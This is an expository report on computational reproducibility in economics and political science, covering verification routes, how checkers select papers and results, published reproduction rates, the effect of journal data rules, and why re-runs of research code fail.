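The routes below are ranked from strongest to weakest, first by whether someone other than the author ran the code on the real data, and then by whether that person got the data from its owner or from the author.

| Route | Who runs the code, and on what | Main gap after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Certification in a secure data centre | An agency's reviewer, on the centre's copy of the raw records | Outsiders must trust the agency and the centre |
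| Temporary access for the data editor | The journal's own team, often on the author's copy | The author's copy may differ from the original |
| Third party with existing access | One outsider, on data she can already use | The journal depends on her competence and independence |
| Reading the code and logs | Nobody except the author | The logs may be wrong or out of date |
| Synthetic data alone | A checker, on invented records | The reported numbers remain untested |

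The order of the first three can change from case to case. The data editor's work on the eBay data was probably about as strong as a certification, and an employee of the Bureau of Labor Statistics can check results better than a data editor who has only the author's file. The last two swap places if the author supplies no logs, because a run on synthetic data at least shows that the code works. A journal could also combine them with little extra work.

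This ranking is based on what each checker can see. There seems to be no comparison of how many errors each route catches. Vilhuber reports only that papers with confidential data were generally very reproducible once someone had access to the data.

He also argues that authors take more care if someone else might later run their code on the same data. The number of possible checkers varies between datasets. In October 2021, 1,042 researchers were working on active projects with Census Bureau data in the US government's research data centres, while only a handful of people had ever used the eBay data. He hypothesises that a single independent checker may be enough to keep authors careful.

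In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of chloroquine and COVID-19 deaths that had no such checker. When independent reviewers later tried to examine the study, the company Surgisphere refused to give them the full dataset, and the authors retracted the paper two weeks after publication.

Access can also disappear later. The property company Zillow used to give academics free access to its records of house sales, but stopped taking new requests in July 2021. For papers that use those records, a check before publication may be the only one an outsider ever makes.

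## How do these checks choose what to re-run?

Re-running a paper takes time, so somebody has to choose which papers to check and which numbers in them. The right choice depends on what the check is for. A check can deter mistakes, because authors prepare their code more carefully when they expect somebody to run it. It can also give an estimate of how many published results are wrong, or find errors in a particular paper so that the author can correct them, but few selection rules do all three well.

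Journals have no common rule for choosing what to re-run. *Overcoming Barriers to Computational Reproducibility* (2026), written by a group that includes journal reproducibility editors, reviews the policies of selected journals and finds large differences in requirements and procedures. Outside the journals, the study by Miske and colleagues was part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. Brodeur's teams worked through the Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to re-run recent papers. The Social Science Reproduction Platform is a website where volunteers, mostly students, record their own attempts.

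| Check | How it selects papers | What the checker examines | What it can best establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEA journals | Every accepted paper with a computational part | All tables and figures, if the Lab can run the code | Deterrence and particular errors |
| AEA *Papers and Proceedings* | Every paper | The deposit and README only | Missing documents |
| SCORE | Random sample, then only papers with usable data | One key claim or all main claims | Overall error rate |
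| Institute for Replication | Teams pick from about five papers | Claims the team picks | Particular errors |
| Social Science Reproduction Platform | Volunteers pick any paper | Tables and claims the volunteer picks | Particular errors |
| Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge | Volunteers pick a conference paper | Claims the volunteer picks | Particular errors |
| Conference artifact badges | Authors apply | Materials the authors submit | That one paper's materials work |
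| Complaints | A reader reports a problem | The disputed result | Particular errors |

### Every accepted paper

According to the AEA Data Editor, the AEA's rule covers any article with a computational component, whether statistical analysis or simulation, and exempts only papers without one, such as pure theory. This is the best rule for deterrence because no author can hope that the Lab will pick someone else's paper.

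But the Lab does not examine every paper in the same depth, because it cannot always get the data, software and computing power needed to run the code. When it only reads the code, it may still test whether the author's instructions for getting the data work, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code*.

*Papers and Proceedings*, which publishes short papers from the association's annual meeting, gets much less checking. The Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA: Instructions for Papers and Proceedings checks* has the student fill in a form on items such as the deposit's title, its summary, the format of the README and the absence of zipped files. If everything required is there, she accepts the deposit with a message that nobody has verified the computations. If the invented wage study had appeared in this journal, she would not have seen the 0.074.

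These authors still have to follow the full data and code policy. The AEA Data Editor's *Preparing Replication Packages for 2026 AEA Papers and Proceedings* warns that they must fix any errors or omissions readers find later. For these papers, then, the AEA checks the paperwork itself and relies on readers to report errors in the numbers.

The Lab also has to decide whether to run the code again when an author resubmits. According to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA: Revision reports after author resubmission*, the student will probably have to run it again if the previous report required changes to the code, the replication steps or the findings, but should not need to if it required only data citations or changes to the README. An author could break a program while tidying up the README, but the student would see in the Lab's repository that the code had changed.

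### Random samples and missing data

A checker can estimate how often published results are wrong from a sample of papers that resembles the rest. To get such a sample for SCORE, Miske and colleagues started with 62 well-regarded journals, which researchers had nominated informally, and aimed to take five papers from each journal for each year from 2009 to 2018. A paper qualified only if it had a statistically significant result that supported a claim in its abstract, so the sample represents prominent positive findings rather than everything these journals print.

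This produced 3,000 papers, from which the project drew a stratified random sample of 600, sampling within groups to keep the mix of journals and years about the same. Coders then searched for each paper's data online and emailed the author if they found none. They obtained the authors' data for 146 papers and found source data for rebuilding the dataset for another 37. Data availability had a large effect on the mix of disciplines.

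| Stage | Papers | Political science | Economics | Psychology | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a claim | 3,000 | 14% | 17% | 24% | 20% |
| Random draw for reproduction | 600 | 14% | 17% | 24% | 20% |
| Usable data found | 183 | 27% | 23% | 22% | 9% |
| At least one reproduction completed | 148 | 29% | 22% | 19% | 9% |

Education and sociology make up the rest. Political science's share doubled and business's share halved, almost entirely when the project looked for data. The volunteers who ran the code then chose papers whose methods, software and topics they knew. In the end, the project could score 145 papers.

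The shift between disciplines is fairly easy to correct. The rate of at least approximate reproduction was 72% for the 145 papers. Giving political science, economics and the other disciplines combined their original weights lowers it to about 69%.

Within a discipline, researchers who share their data may differ from those who do not, which is the harder problem. Someone who keeps tidy files can both answer the email and get the same numbers again, in which case the 145 papers would look better than the rest. Miske and colleagues say the extent of this effect is unknown. The rate for the original 600 papers would be about 17% if none of the 455 unscored papers reproduced, and 93% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the random draw alone cannot rule them out.

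More than one team worked on 62 of the claims, so the project also had to choose between re-runs. Miske and colleagues kept whichever result came closest to the original. They describe this rule as maximally generous, and it can only have raised the rate.

For *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, researchers drew 204 papers at random from *Science*, which at the time required authors to provide data and code on request. They obtained materials for about 44% of the papers and tried to reproduce a random subset of those. Testing only a subset saved work, but the results could represent only the papers for which they had obtained materials.

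### Papers that volunteers pick

The Institute for Replication finds some of its teams through recommendations from its board of editors and others through "replication games", one-day events where small groups of researchers from the same subfield work on a paper together. About three weeks before the games, each team gets a list of around five recent papers and picks one.

Brodeur asked the teams why they chose their papers, and they could give more than one reason. About 45% mentioned the methods, 36% the journal, 25% the time needed to reproduce the results and 19% the size of the replication package. The Institute assigned papers to another 13.6%.

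Only 3.6% of teams picked a paper because of what they already believed about whether its results would hold up. Teams that deliberately chose weak papers would make the literature look worse than it is. Brodeur reports that choosing a paper out of suspicion was more common among less experienced researchers.

The greater bias probably makes the results look too good. The 110 papers come from 12 prestigious journals that enforce their data policies, and nearly all the papers had a package with cleaned data and code. Brodeur therefore warns that the results may be an optimistic upper bound. To test a less selective list, he examined 75 articles from four 2022 volumes of the *Journal of Development Economics*, which also requires authors to share their data. Only 14 linked to a replication package, and he got seven more by emailing the authors.

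Another drawback of choosing by run time is that authors who make their work easy to check are more likely to be checked, because teams prefer a small, quick package to one whose code runs for a week. I doubt many authors would slow down their code to avoid a check, but the rule gives them no reason to speed it up.

Volunteers on the Social Science Reproduction Platform have even more freedom to choose which papers to re-run. *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis* (Brodeur, Sung and colleagues, 2025) compared the platform's papers with a random sample from the top 100 economics journals. About 40% of the platform's papers came from the five most prestigious journals, versus 5% of the random sample. Volunteers also tend to skip papers without public data, often without recording that they looked at them.

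The Institute partly filled this gap with a list of 165 papers for which it had found no usable materials. If a paper passes only when every result that volunteers assessed reproduces, 69% of economics papers pass when papers without usable materials are excluded, and 30% pass when they are counted as failures.

These selections are poor for estimating an overall error rate but suited to finding particular errors. A team that picks a paper for its methods probably understands them and can look for mistakes that an undergraduate following the README would miss. Brodeur's teams spent an average of 13 working days on a paper. About 8% spent more than 100, typically because they had found major coding errors or other problems and had to discuss them with the authors.

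### Badges and complaints

Many computer science conferences invite authors whose papers have been accepted to submit their code and data, called artifacts, to a separate committee. A paper can earn a badge if the artifacts are publicly available, if they work, or if the committee uses them to obtain the paper's main results. A paper stays accepted if its authors do not apply.

A badge of the last kind is good evidence about the paper that carries it, but the share of papers with badges is not a success rate, because authors can opt out. An author may opt out because she expects the check to fail, because her employer owns the code, or because she has no time before the deadline, and a reader cannot tell which. Being able to opt out also makes the check a weak deterrent, since a careless author loses only a badge that she might never have wanted.

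A badge for sharing data is weaker evidence that a paper's results can be reproduced than a badge for reproduced results. In *What's in a Badge?*, Crüwell and colleagues audited an issue of the journal *Psychological Science*, which they chose because it was the first in which every research article had an Open Data badge. At least three researchers tried to reproduce each of the 14 articles. All 14 supplied some data, but only six supplied analysis code, and the team rated only one as exactly reproducible. Auditing the whole issue kept the team from picking easy or suspicious papers within it, but 14 articles are too few to say much about other issues.

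Complaints select papers in the opposite way, since a reader usually reports a paper because something in it looks wrong. This makes them an efficient way to find errors. But if eight out of ten complaints were justified, it would not follow that 80% of all papers contain errors. Complaints also depend on readers, so someone who writes a famous paper is more likely to face one than someone whose package nobody downloads.

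### Which numbers inside a paper

After choosing a paper, the checker has to choose which of its results to check. The AEA checks every table and figure. The Econometric Society, which publishes *Econometrica*, also checks all numbers in the text, and its checks include the online appendices, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

Some programs take too long to re-run in full, so the Society's data editor may ask the author for a shorter version, such as one that repeats a simulation fewer times. Running the shorter version shows that the program works, but it usually gives somewhat different numbers, so it can't confirm the printed ones. Even when the Society checks every number, it does not look for cases where the code does something other than what the author intended.

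SCORE took one key claim from each of 400 of its 600 papers and all main claims from the other 200. It favored papers whose materials it was likely to get when choosing those 200, so they were not a random sample. The 145 papers it scored had between one and 37 claims each. Miske and colleagues gave each paper the same total weight, so each claim in a paper with four claims counted as a quarter. Otherwise, the paper with 37 claims would have counted as much as 37 papers with one claim each.

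Checking one key claim takes little work and covers the number readers are most likely to remember. For the wage study, this would be the 0.080, so the check would find the error. But it would miss a wrong number in the table of summary statistics, which another researcher might later use.

If checkers choose the results themselves, they may reach different verdicts on the same paper. The Social Science Reproduction Platform scores each result from 1, for no data or code, to 10, for a result that volunteers can reproduce from the raw data. The highest and lowest scores for the same paper differed by 2.9 points on average, partly because volunteers had looked at different tables.

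### Forty results with four errors

Suppose a paper reports 40 results, of which 4 are wrong, and the checker has time for 5. If she draws them at random, there are C(40,5) = 658,008 possible sets of five. Of these, C(36,5) = 376,992 contain only correct results. Her chance of catching at least one error is therefore

1 − C(36,5) ÷ C(40,5) = 1 − 0.573, or about 43%.

If four of a paper's 40 results are wrong, a data editor who picks results at random would need to check 21 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Even then she would probably not find all four, so a journal that wants a correct paper should check every result.

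A small sample is much more useful for estimating an error rate across many papers. If she drew 5 results from each of 100 such papers, she would expect about 50 errors among the 500 results, and her estimate of 10% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. With the same effort she could check 12 or 13 papers in full and fix their errors, but she would know less about the other papers.

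This works only if she can re-run whatever she draws. Suppose 10 of the 40 results use confidential data that she cannot get, and 3 of the 4 errors are among them. If she draws 5 of the other 30, she has a 17% chance of catching the one remaining error. Over many such papers, her estimate of the error rate would approach 3.3% instead of the true 10%, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

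Advance notice can have a similar effect. If the author knows which 5 results the checker will re-run, she can go over those 5 and ignore the rest. On average this removes half an error from the paper. The checker then reports an error rate of zero, although about one in ten of the other 35 results is still wrong.

If the author knows only that the checker will draw 5 of the 40 results, each has a one in eight chance of being selected. Suppose she needs half an hour to go over a result, each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, and every error the checker finds causes her 80 hours of delay and extra work. Skipping a result then causes her 0.1 × 1/8 × 80 hours, or one hour, of delay and work on average, so it is worth going over all 40. If an error caused her only 20 hours, the average would be 15 minutes, and going over them would not be worth it. When the journal checks every result,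 as the AEA tries to do, going over them is worthwhile even at 20 hours per error, because skipping a result then causes her two hours on average.

A checker who cannot re-run everything should therefore announce early that she will check a sample, but draw it only after the author has submitted the final numbers. A rule such as "check the main claim in the abstract" is weaker because authors can guess which number will be checked. That did no harm in SCORE, because the papers had already been published when the project began. The project could therefore measure how careful the authors had been without its influence, but could not make them more careful.

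## How often do published results fail to reproduce, and do journal rules help?

Researchers who have re-run published work report success rates from under 20% to about 95%. Fields and periods differ, but much of the range comes from how closely each team requires a re-run to match the published number, and whether it counts papers that nobody could test as failures or excludes them.

### Economics before data editors

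In an early large replication attempt, *Replication in Empirical Economics* (1986), Dewald, Thursby and Anderson spent two years collecting programs and data from authors in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* and trying to reproduce the published results. They concluded that inadvertent errors in empirical articles were common.

The *American Economic Review* later required authors to supply their files. In *Make Research Data Public?* (2010), Robert Moffitt, then the journal's editor, put compliance at 100% among articles that used nonproprietary data. He estimated that about 10% of submissions to leading economics journals used proprietary data.

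Chang and Li (2015), in *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, tested whether such files worked for 67 papers from 13 economics journals. They counted a success if the files qualitatively reproduced the paper's key result. The invented wage study would have passed, because 0.074 supports the same conclusion as 0.080. Without help from the authors, they succeeded with 22 of the 67 papers, or 33%. With help, they succeeded with 29 of 59, or 49%, after excluding six papers with confidential data and two that needed software they did not own.

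*Reproduce to Validate* (Herbert, Kingi and colleagues, 2024) examined 274 articles from an AEA journal, the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*. The journal has required authors to share data and code since it began in 2009, but these articles date from before the AEA started running the code. Every article came with some materials, but 122 needed confidential or proprietary data, or data that a checker would have had to obtain separately. The team attempted the other 152 and reproduced 68 in full (45%) and 66 in part (43%). Vilhuber, the AEA's own Data Editor, was one of the paper's four authors.

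### Management science and finance

*Management Science* introduced a data and code policy in 2019. For *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2024), Fišar, Greiner and colleagues recruited more than 700 reviewers to test nearly 500 of the journal's articles from before and after the change. Among articles under the new policy, the reviewers fully or largely reproduced the results of 95% of those whose data and software they could get. They could not get at least part of the data for 29% of articles, and the reproduction rate across all articles under the policy was 68%. Before the policy, only 12% of authors had volunteered any materials. The reviewers could largely reproduce 55% of those articles, or about 7% of all the articles the journal published in the earlier period.

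*Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, 2024) draws on an experiment in which 168 research teams each answered the same six questions from the same raw data. When Pérignon and colleagues ran the teams' code on that data, they reproduced the teams' answers exactly only 52% of the time, even though no data were missing. No journal had checked these answers, so the rate gives some idea of what a data editor might receive from authors who share everything. The teams also overestimated how well their own work would reproduce.

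### SCORE

In the version of the SCORE study that *Nature* published in April 2026, Miske and colleagues obtained the authors' data for 144 of the 600 randomly drawn papers (24%) and rebuilt it from the original sources for another 38. Analysts tested 143 of these 182 papers. They reproduced 53.6% precisely (95% confidence interval, 46% to 61%) and 73.5% at least approximately (66% to 80%).

The accepted manuscript has slightly different counts, with 145 tested papers and a rate of 72.1%. It also breaks the results down by the materials the analysts had. The paper counts are fractions because a paper with several claims could be split across rows.

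| What the analysts had | Papers | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43% | 73% |
| Original sources only | 39.7 | 11% | 38% |

With both data and code, the analysts could usually run the author's programs, and for 63% of these papers they needed to do little more. With only the data, they had to write new programs from the article's description. With only the data sources, they also had to rebuild the dataset. If they had started from the same public survey as the author but dropped different respondents, even correct code would have given a different coefficient. The low rates in the last row are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to follow a written description than of how many authors misreported their results.

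### The Institute for Replication

Brodeur reports that 85% of 110 economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023 were computationally reproducible. The teams checking them corrected file paths and installed missing add-ons, and did not count these problems as failures. The other 15% had incomplete data or code, or code that did not run or gave inconsistent results.

This standard is looser than the AEA's in one respect, because an AEA author has to fix such problems before the paper appears. A reader who downloads one of Brodeur's 110 packages may still have to fix them herself.

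The 85% figure also doesn't measure whether the results hold under other reasonable analyses. When the same teams changed the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

### Three political science journals

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) automated reproducibility checks. They identified 3,464 empirical papers from 2010 to 2025 in the *American Political Science Review* (APSR), the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) and the *Journal of Politics* (JOP). From these they drew eight per journal per year, 384 in all. The AI model Claude found each paper's replication package, chose which repairs to try and decided what to do next, while fixed programs did all the calculations.

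The software then rounded the coefficients from the author's code to the number of decimals printed in the article's main regression tables and compared the two sets. A paper was "fully reproducible" only if every coefficient matched, and "largely reproducible" if more than 80% did. The wage study would not have been "fully reproducible", because its table reported 0.080 where the code produced 0.074.

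Xu and Yang use a 2017 article by Rueda on vote buying in Colombia to show how the grading works. Of its 35 coefficients, 31 matched exactly. The other four needed survey records that the author could not put in the public package, so the article was graded largely reproducible although nobody had found a mistake in it.

Of the 384 papers, 109 had no package and 24 had a package but restricted data. The workflow could run the remaining 251, and 237 of them (94.4%) were fully reproducible. The workflow repaired coding errors in 10 of the 237, and counting those as failures would lower the rate to about 90%.

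The test is lenient in some ways. It leaves out figures, descriptive tables and simulations, and it ignores standard errors, so a paper could pass even if every significance level were wrong. A long program may also output hundreds of coefficients, and one might round to the published value by chance. Xu and Yang pair each published coefficient with a different output, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

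A second exercise gives some reason to trust the workflow. Earlier researchers had checked the main estimates of 67 papers by hand. The workflow reproduced these estimates exactly for all 55 papers whose packages were available.

### The rates side by side

The table gives two rates for each study, one on a narrow base that excludes some or all of the papers nobody could test, and one on the full sample. Some of the full-sample rates come from dividing the published counts.

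| Study | What counts as success | Rate on the narrow base | Rate on the full sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Li | Key result holds qualitatively | 49% of 59 papers | 43% of 67 |
| Herbert and colleagues | All results reproduced | 45% of 152 articles | 25% of 274 |
| Fišar and colleagues, before the policy | Results largely reproduced | 55% of articles with materials | About 7% |
| Fišar and colleagues, after the policy | Results fully or largely reproduced | 95% of articles with accessible materials | 68% |
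| Pérignon and colleagues (2024) | Exactly the same answer | 52% of about 1,000 answers | The same |
| SCORE, Miske and colleagues | All statistics match | 53.6% of 143 papers | 13% of 600 |
| SCORE, Miske and colleagues | Within 15%, p-values within 0.05 | 73.5% of 143 papers | 17.5% of 600 |
| Institute for Replication, Brodeur | Published results obtained after small repairs | 85% of 110 papers | No random sample |
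| Xu and Yang | Every coefficient in the main regression tables matches | 94.4% of 251 papers | 62% of 384 |

Xu and Yang also weight their sample to match the number of papers each journal published each year, which raises 62% to 67%.

### How SCORE's rate falls from 74% to 17.5%

The successes in SCORE add up to 105.0 papers. Dividing by the 143 tested papers gives the rate of about 74%. Dividing by the 182 papers with usable data gives 58%, and dividing by all 600 gives 17.5%. Miske and colleagues reach the same figure in the manuscript by multiplying two shares:

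share of papers confirmed = share with data × success rate when tested

or 24.3% × 72.1% = 17.5%. The two shares don't quite belong together, because the 24.3% covers only data from authors while the 72.1% includes papers with rebuilt data. In this case it makes almost no difference.

Miske and colleagues argue that the right denominator depends on the question. The 17.5% rate measures how many published results an outsider can confirm, and they call it a minimum because more effort to get the data could only raise it. The higher rate is probably closer to the share of results that authors reported accurately, since many of the papers without data would presumably have reproduced if the data had been available.

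If we exclude the papers that SCORE's analysts rebuilt from original sources, the rate rises to 85%, with about 89 of 105 papers reproducing at least approximately. Brodeur reports the same rate. The two projects used different standards, so the exact match is a coincidence, but it suggests that most of the apparent gap between them comes from which papers they included, since Brodeur's teams almost always had a package and SCORE's analysts often did not.

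Counting claims instead of papers also changes the rate. In the manuscript, 80% of SCORE's 553 claims reproduced at least approximately, compared with 72% of its papers. Papers with many claims did better than papers with one.

An AI developer's evaluation report would raise the same problem. Suppose a report contains 80 scores, and an outside checker can get the transcripts for only 20. She re-scores those transcripts and confirms 19 of the 20 scores. She could truthfully say that 95% of the scores she tested were correct, or that she had confirmed 24% of the scores in the report. The first number would be misleading if the developer had chosen which transcripts to release.

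### Rules and the sharing of data

Journal rules can raise the number of confirmed papers by getting more authors to share their materials or by making the shared materials work better. The evidence that they increase sharing is much stronger.

In economics, Chang and Li excluded papers with confidential data and obtained files for 29 of 35 papers (83%) in journals that required them, compared with 11 of 26 (42%) in journals that did not. A weaker requirement, to share materials on request, yielded them for only 44% of the sampled *Science* papers. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of reproducible research, gives a final success rate of 26%.

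For SCORE, Miske and colleagues looked up which rules each journal had when it published each paper.

| What the journal required | Papers with authors' data | Papers tested | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 of 511 (16%) | 87 | 40% | 66% |
| Data | 14 of 16 (88%) | 14 | 71% | 79% |
| Data and code | 45 of 68 (66%) | 40 | 72% | 81% |
| Data, code and a reproducibility check | 5 of 5 | 4 | 65% | 95% |

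The share of papers with data is about four times as high in journals that require data and code as in journals with no rule, but the success rate among tested papers is only about 1.2 times as high. Multiplying the share by the success rate suggests that an outsider could confirm roughly 11% of papers in journals without a rule and 54% in journals that required data and code. More than nine tenths of that difference would remain if both groups had the higher success rate and differed only in sharing.

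Sharing was more common under rules covering only data than under rules covering both data and code. This unexpected difference may be due to the small number of papers under data-only rules (16) and to SCORE counting restricted data as unavailable. All 11 papers with restricted data were in economics journals, several of which required both data and code.

Journals with and without rules also differ by field. By 2018, 78% of SCORE's economics and political science journals had at least one of these rules, compared with 7% of its journals in other fields. Comparing journals by their rules therefore largely means comparing economics and political science with psychology, business, education and sociology. The success rates of tested papers differ by field too.

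| Field | Papers with authors' data | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 54% | 65% | 83% |
| Economics | 39% | 67% | 73% |
| Other fields | 15% | 38% | 65% |

Political scientists may share more because their journals require it. They may also rely more on public election results and surveys, which anyone can share, whereas psychologists may have promised participants confidentiality. We can't tell from the field averages how much each explanation contributes.

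Comparing journals in the same broad field isolates the effect of a sharing rule a little better. SCORE drew ten papers each from the *American Economic Review*, which had a sharing rule throughout the period, and the *Review of Financial Studies*, which did not require code until 2020. Seven of the *American Economic Review* papers came with data, and the other three used restricted data but came with code. Only one of the *Review of Financial Studies* papers came with either. Finance researchers often use commercial databases that they are not allowed to share, so this comparison probably still overstates the rule's effect.

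### Before and after the political science rules

Studying the same journals over time avoids comparing psychologists with economists. In 2014, editors of 27 political science journals promised to require public data by January 2016, as part of the Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT) initiative. The 27 included the three journals that Xu and Yang studied. Xu and Yang date the change to 2015 for AJPS and JOP and to 2016 for APSR, and count papers without usable materials as failures.

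| Journal | Before | After | Required deposit from | Checked results from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APSR | 16.9% | 73.0% | 2016 | About 2021 |
| AJPS | 47.0% | 84.4% | 2012 | 2015 |
| JOP | 20.6% | 81.2% | 2015 | About 2021 |
| All three | 29.6% | 79.8% | | |

The increase of 50 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The confidence interval for the combined rate was 22% to 37% before and 75% to 85% after.

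Almost all of the rise in the reproduction rate seems to come from authors depositing their materials. Xu and Yang found few failures in any period among packages with usable data. If the success rate for such packages was 94.4% throughout, the share of papers with usable materials must have risen from about 31% to about 85% to produce the two overall rates. In SCORE, more recent papers were also more likely to have data, but among the papers that analysts tested, the year of publication made no detectable difference to whether results reproduced.

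Other things also changed over these 16 years. Researchers got used to public archives such as the Harvard Dataverse, and those who trained more recently may have learned to keep better files. Old files also disappear. An author who posted her data on a university web page in 2011 and later changed jobs might now have no package that anyone can find. All three journals changed their rules within about a year of each other, and Xu and Yang have no comparison group of journals that kept their old rules.

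They argue that the timing points to the rules rather than a general trend, and the details mostly support this. The share of papers announcing a package jumped at APSR around 2016, whereas at AJPS and JOP it had been high since the early 2010s. But even at those two journals, papers did not reliably come with usable data until after the 2015 rules. A general change in habits would probably have been more gradual and would not have matched the dates of each journal's rules so closely.

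Similarly, in the 12 journals Brodeur studied, the share of papers with a package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor during that time, much of the increase came in the first year after the appointment. At *Management Science*, the share of authors supplying materials rose from 12%, when sharing was voluntary, to a large majority. Since these changes happened at different journals in different years, the simplest explanation is that deposit rules cause more authors to deposit.

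### What a check adds to a sharing rule

The benefit of also running the code is much harder to estimate. In SCORE, the precise rate was 65% for journals that ran checks and 72% for journals that only required data and code. The 65% figure rests on only four papers. At a true rate of 72%, the standard error for four papers would be √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 4), or about 22 percentage points, which is much larger than the 7-point gap. On the looser standard, the same four papers had the highest rate, at 95%. Miske and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, in which the odds of a worse outcome were about a third as high for journals with checks as for journals with no rules. The confidence interval for this odds ratio ran from 0.04 to 2.42, so the data are compatible with a huge benefit or a sizeable harm.

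SCORE also can't be used to test today's checks, because the latest papers it studied were published in 2018. About 3% of its 62 journals ran checks that year, and the AEA's Lab began work in 2019.

Xu and Yang conclude more confidently that verification, not just mandatory deposit, drove the improvement in political science. Their main reason is that AJPS began checking first and has the highest reproduction rate. Their figures give this only weak support. JOP ran no checks for the first six years after its 2015 rule, yet its rate over the whole period after the rule is just three points below that of AJPS. JOP also improved more, by 61 points against 37, partly because AJPS had required deposits since 2012 and so started from a higher level. APSR, which also began checking around 2021, is 11 points behind AJPS, but the standard error of that gap is about six points, so it could be due to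 chance. It would help to compare the years just before and after 2021 at APSR and JOP, when checks were added but the deposit rule stayed the same, but the averages combine those years.

Checks probably help enforce the sharing rule. An editor can publish a paper without noticing that its package is empty, but a checker who tries to run the package will notice. At APSR, the share of papers with a stated package climbed steeply again when the journal introduced its own checks, several years after it first required deposits. All five SCORE papers from journals with checks had data, compared with two thirds of those from journals that required data and code but did not check them.

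How many wrong numbers a check also removes depends on how strictly one counts them. By Xu and Yang's measure, only about 6% of usable packages fell short, so even a perfect check could not help much. Herbert and colleagues fully reproduced only 45% of the articles they attempted from a journal that had a sharing rule but no check. The finance teams' code gave the same answer only 52% of the time. If these stricter tests are the better guide, a data editor has a lot to correct.

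Data editors' checks may explain part of the gap between the 45% from that AEA journal and Brodeur's 85%, since most of his 12 journals had a data editor. Brodeur suggests that editorial policies may partly explain why his rate is higher than those of earlier studies. But the gap may also exist because his teams could mostly choose their papers, which were newer, and because the two projects graded the results differently. Herbert's team reproduced another 43% of articles in part, and some of those might have passed under a different standard.

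Selection also makes the comparison harder. Before a journal requires sharing, those who share are mostly volunteers, who may be unusually careful. A new rule brings in everyone else, so the success rate among shared packages could fall even if nobody became more careless. A check might keep the rate steady by making the less careful authors fix their code. The flat rate in political science could reflect this, or it could mean that the check had no effect. Miske and colleagues add that a burdensome rule could lead authors to deposit files that other people can't use. At *Management Science*, however, volunteers had a success rate of only 55%, and authors under its rule did better.

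A new sample could help show whether journal rules improve reproducibility. By mid-2025, 19% of SCORE's 62 journals ran reproducibility checks, up from 3% in 2018. Among the journals outside economics and political science, 43% had at least one of the three rules, up from 7%. Researchers could compare psychology journals before and after they adopted a rule, and use the journals that still had none to measure the general trend.

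The AEA's Lab could measure the effect of its check more directly. It could compare the first report in its repository with the published article for a few hundred papers and count the numbers that changed, including changes such as 0.080 to 0.074.

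## Why do re-runs fail, and what does a failure show?

Re-running a paper requires getting the files, installing the software, running the programs and comparing the output with the article. A re-run can fail at any of these steps, and what the failure shows depends on the step. A missing folder is a much smaller problem than a coefficient that comes out at half its printed size.

Two studies ran thousands of authors' programs automatically and counted the errors. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) downloaded 2,109 replication packages from the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. The packages held 9,078 files in R, a free statistical language. The team ran each file on a machine without the author's settings, tried three versions of R, and allowed up to an hour. A file passed if it finished without an error in any version.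 Of the 3,830 files with a clear outcome, 952 (25%) passed. The team excluded another 3,829 files that ran out of time. With those included, the pass rate would be between 12% and 62%, depending on how many would have passed with more time.

Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested notebooks that hold code, explanations and the output from the author's last run, so they could compare new output with old without opening the article. In 2023 they tried to run 15,817 Python notebooks, found through biomedical papers that linked to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In the table, the rows for other errors and unclear outcomes are what remains after subtracting the counts they report.

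| What happened | Notebooks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The listed software would not install | 5,429 | 34.3% |
| The program could not find or load an add-on | 6,588 | 41.7% |
| The program could not find or open a file | 1,249 | 7.9% |
| The code used a name that nothing had defined | 390 | 2.5% |
| Other errors | 873 | 5.5% |
| No clear outcome | 85 | 0.5% |
| Ran, with different results | 324 | 2.0% |
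| Ran, with identical results | 879 | 5.6% |

Software problems stopped 76% of the notebooks, most of them probably before any analysis had begun. But Samuel and Mietchen recorded only the first error in each notebook. Programs usually load add-ons in their opening lines and data later, so a missing add-on can hide a missing data file. The table therefore probably undercounts problems that occur later in a run.

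### Missing data and missing code

*Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* found that all the code ran for 36 of 133 ecology papers. Missing or misnamed files were the most common cause of failure, affecting 45 of the other 97 papers. Outdated add-ons affected 17, and references to data or variables that did not exist also affected 17. A paper could be counted under more than one cause.

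Some re-runs also fail because the code is no longer at its link. Samuel and Mietchen found that 122 of the GitHub repositories in the articles they studied had disappeared, including all 49 that were already missing when they first tried two years earlier.

The author is not always at fault. When Brodeur could not find the packages for some papers in the *Journal of Development Economics*, he wrote to their authors. Some replied that they had given the journal their files and were surprised not to see them online. Others had never heard of the journal's sharing policy.

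Authors often post the cleaned data and the regression program but leave out the raw data or the cleaning program. Brodeur and colleagues found that 14% of economics papers on the Social Science Reproduction Platform reproduced from the raw data and another 16% only from the cleaned data. If the invented wage study were in the second group, a checker could get 0.074 from the cleaned file but could not check how the author had chosen her 3,000 records.

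### Code that stops

Many programs begin by opening a folder on the author's computer, such as C:/Users/Maria/wages, and stop on any machine that lacks it. Trisovic and colleagues wrote a program that removed such paths, converted unusual text formats and added lines to install missing add-ons. These changes raised the success rate from 25% to 40%. They cleared every error from R's command for choosing a folder and did not break any file that had worked before. But most files then ran into another, more complex error.

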